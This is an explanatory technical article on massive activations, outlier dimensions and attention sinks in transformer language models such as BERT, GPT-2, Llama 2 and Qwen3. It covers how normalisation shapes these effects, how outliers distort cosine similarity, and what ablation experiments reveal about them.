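# Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks in transformers, and what it costs to remove them

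## How a transformer stores, normalises and mixes its activations

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and revises those lists layer by layer until they yield a prediction of the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that a few activations in a trained transformer are far larger than the rest, with the largest reaching hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. Attention is the mechanism through which one token's list draws on the lists of others, and much of it often goes to a single token with little meaning, typically the first in the text.

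People who study what a model computes use attention weights and activations as evidence. They can be misled by a token that collects attention while contributing almost nothing, or by a single number that dominates every comparison between two lists of activations. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include harder interpretation among the effects of lopsided attention.

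### The residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector for each token. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, that vector has 4,096 entries, and each entry is one dimension. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. It then goes through 64 blocks, alternately attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. A block computes an update of the same length and adds it to the vector, so the vector after any number of blocks is a running sum:

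$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_i$$

Here $h_1$ is the embedding and $F_j$ is the update from block $j$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which all layers communicate. Whatever one block adds stays there unless a later block adds its negative, so a single large value can persist through many blocks. If block 4 adds 1,000 to one dimension and each of the next fifty blocks changes that dimension by about 1, the entry is still close to 1,000 at the end.

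Feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the form that the Llama family uses:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Two matrices each turn the input into a longer vector, with 11,008 entries in a model of this size. The function SiLU pushes strongly negative entries of one of these vectors towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The block then multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, written $\odot$, and a third matrix brings the product back to 4,096 entries. Where SiLU changes little, the block multiplies two numbers that both grow in proportion to the input, so its output grows with the input's square and extreme values can easily start there.

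### Normalisation, before or after the block

Blocks train badly on inputs of unpredictable size, so transformers normalise. The Llama models and many others use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced. It divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight $g_i$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}$$

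LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries first and adds a learned bias at the end. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that the subtraction was unnecessary. Their models did about as well without it, and running time fell by 7 to 64 per cent.

When one entry of a vector is very large, RMSNorm shrinks the others. For example, with the learned weights set to 1, the vector (2, 1, −1, 2) has a root-mean-square of about 1.58 and normalises to about (1.26, 0.63, −0.63, 1.26). If the first entry is 100 instead, the root-mean-square rises to about 50 and the vector normalises to about (2.00, 0.02, −0.02, 0.04). The last three entries started with the same values in both vectors, but dividing by the larger root-mean-square brings them close to zero.

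RMSNorm also limits the size of the large entry. An entry's square cannot exceed the sum of all the squares, so before the learned weights are applied, no normalised entry can exceed the square root of the number of dimensions. This limit is 2 in the example and 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. If one of those 4,096 entries is 1,000 and the rest are 1, RMSNorm turns the 1,000 into about 63.9 and each 1 into about 0.06.

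Whether normalisation touches the residual stream itself depends on where it sits. There are two main layouts:

$$\text{post-norm:}\quad h_{i+1} = \text{Norm}\big(h_i + F_i(h_i)\big)$$

$$\text{pre-norm:}\quad h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i\big(\text{Norm}(h_i)\big)$$

The original 2017 transformer was post-norm. It normalised the sum after every block, so the stream entered each block at a standard size. Pre-norm normalises only the copy that goes into the block and leaves the sum alone. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) explains why pre-norm became the default in large models such as GPT-3 and Llama. Training sends an error signal, the gradient, backwards through the network. In a post-norm network the gradient passes through a normalisation at every block, and by the paper's rough estimate it shrinks each time by a factor of about √2, or about four billion over 64 blocks. Pre-norm gives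 the gradient an uninterrupted path along the sum.

The drawback of pre-norm is that nothing rescales the stream after each addition. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked models with 1.5 billion parameters from initialisation through their first 6.3 billion tokens of training. With post-norm, the variance of the stream stayed roughly constant across blocks. With pre-norm, it rose gently with depth at the start of training, and exponentially once training had amplified the blocks' outputs. Some open models, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, therefore also normalise each block's output before adding it to the stream.

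### Attention

Attention blocks are where tokens exchange information. Each block consists of heads that work side by side, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. A head multiplies the normalised vector of every token by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value, each with 128 entries. To update token $t$, the head takes the dot product of $t$'s query with the key of each token $j$ and divides it by the square root of 128. The result is a score $s_{tj}$. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

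$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{k \le t} e^{s_{tk}}}$$

The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. One more matrix maps the total back to 4,096 dimensions, and the block adds the result to $t$'s residual stream. The sum in the denominator stops at $t$ because the model must predict later tokens without access to them. As a result, the first token can attend only to itself, and it is the only token that every token can attend to.

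Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and values determine what information it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. A token can receive an attention weight of 0.9 and still contribute almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one. If a head scores three tokens 0, 0 and 0, each gets a third of the attention. Scores of −5, −5 and −5 give the same result, since only the differences between scores count. So a head whose query matches none of the keys cannot give every token a low weight. It can, however, concentrate the weight on one token, as when scores of 5, 0 and 0 produce weights of about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. Su and colleagues report that a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks starts from the idea that attention has to go somewhere even when no token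 is relevant.

### Loss, perplexity and quantization

After the last block, the model normalises each vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text.

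Perplexity is the number e raised to that average. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and lower is better. The 7-billion-parameter baseline that Sun and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 10.1, which is a loss of about 2.31. When they doubled the training data, perplexity fell to 9.5. A modification that moves perplexity from 10.1 to 10.0 lowers the loss by about 0.01, a sixth of the reduction from doubling the data. Perplexities are comparable only between models that use the same test text and split it into tokens the same way.

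Quantization stores a model's weights or activations in fewer bits, say 8 instead of 16, by rounding every number to one of a limited set of levels. If the levels are evenly spaced, one huge value widens the gaps between them, so ordinary values round to the same level or to zero.

### What "unconstrained" means

The loss depends only on the predictions, so it does not directly constrain the length of the vectors in the residual stream or which dimension holds which information. The pre-norm layout does not fix these either.

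Multiplying a vector by 10 also multiplies its root-mean-square by 10, so RMSNorm returns exactly the same output and the next block receives the same input. McClendon and colleagues write that, in a pre-norm model, a single dimension can also grow very large without much altering what the next block computes. This holds only for an entry that already dominates its vector, because an ordinary entry cannot become an outlier without changing the block's input. In the example above, raising the first entry from 2 to 100 changed the normalised vector a great deal, but raising it again from 100 to 1,000 would change it hardly at all, to about (2.000, 0.002, −0.002, 0.004).

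A vector's size also matters during training. Normalisation divides the gradient passing back through it by the vector's root-mean-square, so tokens with very large vectors get weak gradients there. Most training recipes also include weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so indirectly restrains the growth of the residual stream, though neither effect sets a target size.

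The architecture does not single out any direction in the residual stream. If we rotate every vector in the stream and adjust each matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it, all the coordinates change but the model still computes the same function. This also works with RMSNorm if its learned weights are first folded into the matrix that follows. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that a random rotation had a negligible effect on the loss of a small model with a simplified RMSNorm.

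If the coordinates are arbitrary, large features should be spread over many of them. A randomly oriented vector of length 1,000 in 4,096 dimensions would have entries of around 16, which is 1,000 divided by the square root of 4,096. An entry of 1,000 in one dimension means that something in training favours the coordinate axes. The three researchers provisionally suspect Adam, the usual optimiser, which scales the update of each weight separately.

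Softmax requires the attention weights in every head to sum to one, a constraint that has no counterpart in the residual stream.

### Three phenomena and where they occur

Extreme values appear in three places, and their names overlap. Kim and colleagues use "massive activations" for the general growth of the residual stream under pre-norm. Sun and colleagues use it only for extreme entries at a handful of tokens, which is the more common sense. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, call a dimension that is large across most tokens a "residual sink"; the older name is "outlier dimension".

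Qiu and colleagues found massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba. The first two are easy to confuse in this model because dimension 1423 is large at most tokens and also exceeds 1,000 at the first token. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with a learned substitute for the sink token, the same researchers found outlier dimensions but no massive activations, and no attention sinks at real tokens.

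| Phenomenon | Where it occurs | In Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | A fixed dimension of the residual stream, across most tokens | Dimension 1423 is large at most tokens |
| Massive activation | A fixed dimension of the residual stream, at a few tokens only | Dimensions 1423 and 1806 exceed 1,000 at the first token |
| Attention sink | A token in the attention pattern, with high weight from many later tokens | The first token receives high attention from nearly all others |

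## Outlier dimensions in BERT, GPT-2 and later models

Researchers know outlier dimensions best from small models of 2018 and 2019, especially BERT and GPT-2. Google trained BERT to fill in hidden words, so each token can attend to tokens before and after it. The base version has 12 layers, 768 dimensions and about 110 million parameters. BERT is post-norm, so the output of each layer's final LayerNorm is the residual stream itself. OpenAI's GPT-2 predicts the next token and is pre-norm. The main studies of these models date from 2021 to 2023, and researchers have since found outlier dimensions in models more than a thousand times larger.

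### What counts as an outlier dimension

An outlier dimension is unusually large at most tokens, but researchers have no agreed threshold for "unusually large". *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) identified outliers using the LayerNorm weights, which give each dimension a learned scale and a learned bias. It counted a dimension as an outlier if both its scale and its bias were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. For RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, it lowered the threshold to two standard deviations.

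Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, added the requirement that disabling the dimension reduce accuracy on a reference task by at least five times the usual amount. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, defined outliers by their activations, counting any dimension whose variance is at least five times the average.

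These definitions can give different results, because a dimension can be large without varying. An entry that equals 50 at every token has a large average and no variance, while one that swings between −50 and 50 can have an average of zero and a large variance. Each distorts comparisons between vectors in a different way.

### How one dimension takes over cosine similarity

The usual way to measure how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It is also a sum with one term for each dimension:

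$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_d v_d}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The term $u_i v_i / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$ is the contribution of dimension $i$ to the cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$. Take the vectors (10, 1, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 1, 0). Their dot product is 100 and each has length √101, so the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. The first dimension contributes all of it. Without that dimension, the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the cosine is 0.

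In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh reported that randomly chosen tokens in BERT and GPT-2 have surprisingly high cosine similarity. He measured this property, called anisotropy, as the average cosine between random pairs of tokens. The finding suggested that all of a model's vectors lie in a narrow cone.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked whether the whole space has this shape or only a few dimensions produce it. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions and 12 layers, and for comparison Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. From Wikipedia text of about 85,000 tokens they drew 500,000 random pairs and averaged each dimension's contribution. The results for one strongly anisotropic layer of each transformer, and for the two older methods, were:

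| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the top dimension | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

They called the dominant ones "rogue dimensions". In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When they removed the top five dimensions, the average cosine similarity stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model, so the cone is real but lies along one or a few axes.

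A high average cosine would do little harm if the outlier dimension added the same amount to every pair, because the ranking of pairs would stay the same. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also checked how well cosines computed without the top dimensions predict the full cosines. With one dimension removed, the remaining dimensions explained 99.8 per cent of the variance for Word2Vec, but only 4.6 per cent in layer 11 of BERT and 2.8 per cent in layer 12 of XLNet. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 81.9 per cent with one dimension removed and 23.2 per cent with three removed. In these BERT, XLNet and GPT-2 layers, which tokens count as similar depends almost entirely on one to three of the 768 dimensions.

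Those values often depend on a token's position or on whether it is a full stop. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens that each begin a text have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Massive activations, which occur at only a few positions, therefore probably account for some of what Timkey and van Schijndel measured in GPT-2. Their method does not separate massive activations from outlier dimensions.

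The remedy they recommend is standardising. For each dimension, subtract its average over a body of text and divide by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

If the first entry in the example above is close to 10 at every token, subtracting the average removes it. Subtraction alone does not help when an entry varies widely between tokens. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0, 0) and (−10, 1, 0, 0) differ only in their first entry, but their cosine is about −0.98. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation across tokens brings the first entry down to the scale of the others.

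The two researchers tested standardising by comparing the models' cosines with human ratings of how similar or related two words are. They used four standard sets of ratings, with 4,577 word pairs in all, and gave each word one vector by averaging over 200 to 500 sentences that contain it. Standardising improved the agreement with human ratings everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. After standardising, late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers or better, contrary to the common belief that late layers lose word meaning. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation helped much less in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary most. Because each word's vector is an average over many sentences, the test measures how well the vectors capture a word's general meaning, but not how well they reflect a particular context.

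In a wider comparison, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested nineteen similarity measures on nineteen models that turn sentences into vectors, the largest with 7 billion parameters. In nine of the models, a single dimension held more than 1 per cent of the total variance. On these, a measure that compares the rank order of the entries agreed with the reference labels better than cosine did, by 0.053 in rank correlation. On the other ten, most of them fine-tuned for comparing sentences, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001. Across all nineteen models, the gain correlated with the top dimension's share of the variance (r = 0.95). Projecting out the dominant directions restored cosine's performance on the affected models and changed it little on the rest, but this also deletes anything else along those directions. The 2021 warning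 therefore still applies to plain language models, including Qwen2.5-7B, but much less to the embedding models that search systems use.

### Disabling a few LayerNorm weights

If outlier dimensions only got in the way of cosine similarity, a model should work as well without them. Kovaleva and colleagues found that it does not. They set the LayerNorm scale and bias of an outlier dimension to zero in every layer, which in a post-norm model holds that entry of the stream at zero from the end of the first layer on. Then they measured the loss on hidden words in Wikipedia text:

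| Model | Full model | Worst single outlier dimension off | All outlier dimensions off | As many random dimensions off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 (two) | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 3.22 | 5.49 (three) | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 3.21 | 6.92 (three) | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 (two) | 2.00 |

In RoBERTa, zeroing 48 weights raises perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600. Disabling random dimensions instead barely affects how well the model fills in missing words.

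BERT-base has its outliers at dimensions 308 and 381. Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a set of language tasks, then disabled both dimensions. Accuracy on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, fell by 27.9 points from 84.1. The score on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, fell by 44.1 from 88.8. Disabling 308 alone mainly affected STS-B, which fell by 23.4 points, while MNLI fell by 2.2. Disabling 381 alone had a larger effect on MNLI, which fell by 13.7 points, than on STS-B, which fell by 4.4.

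Size alone does not explain the damage. Disabling the 24 largest LayerNorm scales and their biases, wherever they occurred in BERT-base, raised the loss only to 2.74, while disabling the same number of scales at dimensions 308 and 381 raised it to 4.53. Unlike the other scales, these are large at the same position in layer after layer. That position seems to depend on chance in training, since two published versions of BERT-base with the same architecture have outliers in different positions and with different signs.

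GPT-2 was more robust. In GPT-2 large, disabling one dimension raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six at once multiplied perplexity by more than 300. Because the model is pre-norm, the group had to disable dimensions by zeroing weights in the last feed-forward matrix of each layer.

Different definitions of an outlier dimension can give conflicting results for the same model. By Kovaleva and colleagues' criterion, multilingual BERT has three outlier dimensions, and it fails when they are removed. But Parupudi classes it among the models whose variance is well spread. A dimension with a large and nearly constant value would explain both results, though Parupudi used whole-sentence vectors, which may also smooth away some of the variation.

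### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues repeated these experiments and found that the size of the entries in dimensions 308 and 381 correlates with how often the token occurs in the training data, far more than in randomly chosen dimensions. For 381, the correlation peaks in layers 4 to 6, where removing the dimension also does the most damage. For 308, the correlation is high in the early layers, but removal does the most damage near the end of the network. RoBERTa has one dimension with each pattern.

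The same dimensions are linked to attention. In BERT's tenth layer, the attention maps of many heads show vertical bars, which mean that most tokens attend to a single token, often punctuation or one of the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Zeroing the outlier dimensions removes the bars. Because of this link, Qiu and colleagues suggest that BERT's outliers largely correspond to massive activations in later models. The attention patterns fit this suggestion, but the number of affected tokens does not. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values in these dimensions at up to 95 per cent of tokens, which makes them outlier dimensions in the sense used here.

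Correlation with frequency does not make frequency the cause, so Puccetti and colleagues trained a smaller BERT three times from the same starting weights on differently prepared text:

- With a separator token after every sentence, the model scored 79.6 on MNLI, and 66.9 without its most damaging outlier.
- With about a tenth as many separators, it scored 79.2, and 47.4 without the outlier.
- With separators after every sentence but many common words swapped for random rare ones, it scored 76.8, and still 74.4 without its most damaging outlier.

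The last of these runs supports the frequency account, since flattening the token distribution nearly eliminated the effect. It also made the model worse, and the researchers acknowledge that a weaker model may have less performance to lose. The run with few separators is hard to explain by the separator alone, because removing the outlier did more damage there than before.

Evidence from outside language is also mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, both with vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens. In a vision transformer, they found two candidate outlier dimensions. Removing them lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 84.9 per cent on an image task with 100 classes, but made almost no difference on a task with ten. If image models have such dimensions too, skewed word frequencies cannot be the whole explanation. The experiments support the group's conclusion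 that the distribution of tokens contributes to outliers. The group also suggests that the architecture itself is not responsible, but this does not follow, because every run used the same architecture. Other possible causes include the optimiser.

### Task knowledge in a single dimension

Rudman and colleagues tested how much information about a task a single outlier dimension contains. They fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no tasks, four times each, and picked the dimension with the highest variance in each fine-tuned model. They then classified each sentence using only that dimension, by whether its value was above or below a threshold they had chosen on training data.

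In GPT-2, the top dimension alone was almost as accurate as the full model. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, it scored 91.7 per cent and the full model 91.8. Averaged over the five tasks, it scored 79.7 per cent and the full model 81.9. For ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, the average fell from 85.4 with the full model to 80.1 with the single dimension. The top dimension was a poor substitute in BERT, where the average fell from 83.6 to 69.4, and in RoBERTa, where it fell from 88.2 to 71.2. In Pythia-410M, an open model for research, it matched the full model's 91.4 per cent on one task, but on another accuracy dropped from 71.9 to 47.7, which is worse than a coin toss.

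When the highest-variance dimension classified poorly, another single dimension often did well. In BERT, the dimension with the fifth-highest variance came within 1 per cent of the full model's accuracy on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. In general, dimensions with higher variance classified better.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions about pretrained models because the researchers chose the dimension after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning pushes the two classes apart, which gives a high variance to any dimension along which they lie far apart. The researchers may therefore have chosen a dimension that fine-tuning had made informative. However, GPT-2's top three outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore probably reuses dimensions that are already large, but this does not show that those dimensions held any information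 about film reviews beforehand.

### Noise or content

Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that rogue dimensions do not drive a model's behavior, but Kovaleva and colleagues could severely damage a model's performance by disabling two of them. A difference in method explains part of this disagreement. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one dimension in one layer at a time, only in the last four layers, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing a dimension hardly changed them. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed dimensions in all layers, and the damage builds up with the number of layers. When they limited the zeroing to the last layer, BERT was not disrupted either, and when they limited it to the last two, the loss rose only from 2.30 to 2.67.

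Damage from setting a dimension to zero also doesn't prove that the dimension carries content. An outlier affects the scale used in every normalisation, so setting it to zero changes all the other normalised entries. In the earlier example, RMSNorm turned (100, 1, −1, 2) into about (2.00, 0.02, −0.02, 0.04). With the first entry at zero, the others become 0.82, −0.82 and 1.63, about forty times larger than the values the rest of the network was trained on. LayerNorm behaves in much the same way. An outlier dimension with the same value at every token would carry no information, but setting it to zero would still severely disrupt the network. Setting it to its average value would be a fairer test of content.

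There is some evidence that what BERT learned in pretraining survives outside the outlier dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both outlier dimensions before fine-tuning rather than after, the model scored only 0.7 to 2.9 points below normal. They had expected this recovery because even a randomly initialized BERT can learn these tasks fairly well, so the result is only weak evidence about what the pretrained model had stored.

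Outlier dimensions do carry information, though, and studies repeatedly link them to word frequency. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues studied the last layer of many modern language models and found that the outlier dimensions there implement a simple heuristic of predicting frequent words. When a frequent word would be wrong, the other dimensions outweigh them. This seems to contradict Puccetti and colleagues, who found that BERT predicted more frequent words after they disabled its outlier dimensions in every layer. But a model damaged that badly may default to common words.

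These dimensions encode a token's frequency and position, and in some fine-tuned models they encode the answer to the task, so on balance "noise" is the wrong word for their role in the model. But they can have a disproportionate effect on comparisons between vectors. A word's frequency is a small part of what a model represents about it, yet in the late layers of BERT or XLNet a single dimension can determine nearly the whole comparison.

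### The same dimensions in much larger models

Outlier dimensions appear in large models as well as small ones. Tim Dettmers and colleagues described outliers in fixed dimensions of GPT-style models in 2022, in work on running large models with 8-bit numbers. Engineers have to handle these dimensions separately when they quantize a model.

Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared four large open models. They fed the same texts to each one and ranked the dimensions by average absolute value over all tokens and layers.

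| Model | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Strong | Yes, above 1,000 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weak | None prominent; the largest value is 38.5 | Yes, dimension 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | None at real tokens | None | Yes |

Qwen3-Next multiplies the output of attention by a learned gate, and GPT-OSS has a learned sink term in the softmax. Both models have outlier dimensions but no massive activations. So outlier dimensions do not depend on massive activations, and a change to attention that removes massive activations should not be expected to remove outlier dimensions. The comparison cannot show that the gate or the sink term eliminated massive activations, because the four models also differ in size, data and much else. The outlier dimensions are also not necessarily as extreme as in earlier models.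 No value in Qwen3-Next exceeds 38.5, while one dimension of XLNet averaged 180.

Qiu and colleagues also looked at the RMSNorm weights in their own model, which has 24.6 billion parameters and 2,048 dimensions. Most of the weights are close to 1, but the weight for dimension 304, which is large at all tokens, deviates from 1 in every layer and falls as low as 0.004. In BERT, by contrast, outlier dimensions have unusually large LayerNorm weights. This is because BERT is post-norm, so the weights act on the residual stream itself and help to make the outlier. In a pre-norm model they act only on the copy that goes into the next block, and here they shrink the outlier in that copy.

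RMSNorm applies the learned weight after the division, so the large entry still counts at full size in the root-mean-square. Suppose dimension 304 accounts for half of a vector's squared length. After the division, its value is 32 and the other entries have a typical size of about 0.71. A weight of 0.004 then reduces the 32 to 0.13. The outlier has made every other entry almost a third smaller, and is itself one of the smaller values when it enters the block. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the dimension serves to rescale the others.

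The block may still use the dimension despite its small weight, because the matrix that follows could compensate with large entries. But when raw residual-stream vectors from this model are compared, dimension 304 can be up to 250 times as large, relative to the other dimensions, as it is in the next block's input.

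## Massive activations at a few tokens

In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, a typical entry of a token's vector has a magnitude of about 0.2, but at the first token of a text one entry exceeds 2,000. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave such values their name in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Setting two of them to zero breaks a 13-billion-parameter model. A different team, Sun and colleagues (2026), later worked out how Llama and Qwen models produce them.

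### What counts as massive

Sun and colleagues (2024) define an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state (the vectors of all tokens after a given layer). They call this definition loose. In their example from Llama 2 7B, they count only the four largest values as massive. The fifth, 157, exceeds 100 but is just under 800 times the median.

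Small models can have entries that have the same effect but fall below both thresholds. An entry's effect on RMSNorm depends on its share of the vector's squared length, and a smaller entry can dominate when there are fewer other dimensions. In a vector with 768 entries, as in the smallest GPT-2, an entry of 90 makes up 91 per cent of the squared length if the rest are 1, even though it is below 100 and only 90 times the median. With 4,096 entries, its share would be 66 per cent.

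The threshold of 100 is also arbitrary, whatever the model's size. Dividing the embeddings and every block's output by 100 would leave a pre-norm model's predictions unchanged, but few, if any, of its activations would still count as massive. Some small models, including GPT-2, do meet the definition. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models from 1 to 32 billion parameters with a weaker test, looking for feed-forward outputs above 100 and more than 10 times the median.

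### Models, tokens and sizes

To locate massive activations, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text. The table gives the five largest magnitudes in one hidden state from each of three models. Mixtral 8x7B has eight feed-forward networks in each layer and sends each token through two of them.

| Model | Dimensions | Five largest magnitudes | Median | Tokens |
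|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415, 2533 | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or newline |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100, 4743 | 1,264; 781; 51; 51; 47 | 0.4 | First token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070, 3398 | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 | First token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

Llama 2 7B therefore produces four massive activations on a text that contains a full stop or a newline, and two on any other text. GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B have them only at the first token. Llama 2 70B has them at more kinds of token, including the "2" in some dates and years, and its largest exceed 15,000. Fine-tuning a model for chat changes them little, although Mixtral's chat version no longer has them at newlines.

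The same researchers checked whether the dimensions with massive activations are also outlier dimensions. Dettmers and colleagues define an outlier dimension as one with magnitudes above 6 at more than 6 per cent of tokens and in more than a quarter of layers. By this definition, the researchers found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none of which carries massive activations. The two can overlap in other models, as in Qwen3-235B-A22B, where dimension 1423 is an outlier dimension and also carries massive activations.

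### Setting the values to zero or to their average

Sun and colleagues (2024) then changed the massive activations only at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run as usual. They measured perplexity on three bodies of text, and accuracy on five multiple-choice tests where guessing would average about 40 per cent.

| Intervention | Llama 2 7B, perplexity on WikiText | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, perplexity on WikiText | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
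|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm, but this is a weak control because changing 0.2 to 0 is a very small change. Setting the massive activations to their averages is a more informative comparison because, unlike zeroing them, it removes only the variation between texts and leaves the scale of the other entries unchanged. This raised perplexity by at most 0.02 on all three bodies of text.

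The researchers conclude that massive activations work as biases, constants that the model adds whatever the input. The values varied little across the 100 sequences. The largest in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the largest in the 13B model varied by about 1 per cent. The model depends on these values being large but can make little use of their exact size, because they dominate their vectors and normalisation therefore removes most of the variation.

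Sun and colleagues (2024) also found massive activations in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. In the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, they appear late in the network, in fixed dimensions but at patches that differ from image to image. Setting the two largest to zero in CLIP lowered accuracy significantly, while setting them to their average made almost no difference. The large version of MAE had no massive activations, but it had an outlier dimension, 927, with large values at every token.

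### Written early, cancelled late

Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the three largest magnitudes in the residual stream across blocks. These magnitudes rise abruptly near the start of the network, stay level through most of it and collapse near the end.

In Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector has an ordinary size until block 4 of 64, the feed-forward block of layer 2, adds extreme values to the affected dimensions. The blocks that follow change these dimensions by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the values barely change. Block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31, then adds values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which returns the vector to an ordinary size.

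In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes the massive activations, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. In Llama 2 13B, block 8 writes them, and blocks 78 and 79 together cancel them. The starting points agree with the 2024 measurements, which placed the first massive activations after layer 2 in the 7B model and after layer 4 in the 13B model.

A block near the end can reliably cancel the massive activations with one fixed response because its input at spike tokens (the tokens that carry these activations) is almost always the same. Before block 4 of Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different spike tokens point in different directions. After block 4, their cosine similarity is close to 1, and RMSNorm turns each of them into nearly the same vector, with a few large entries and the rest close to zero.

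The cancellation is probably necessary for prediction. If an entry of 2,500 remained at the final normalisation, it would dominate the other entries, and the model would make nearly the same prediction whatever the first token was.

### Why almost any first token spikes

The first token gets massive activations because of its position, largely regardless of which token it is. Sun and colleagues (2026) placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text and counted how many became spike tokens. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did (99.65 per cent). The lowest share among seven Llama and Qwen models was 98.4 per cent, in two versions of Qwen2.5. The same tokens rarely spike at later positions.

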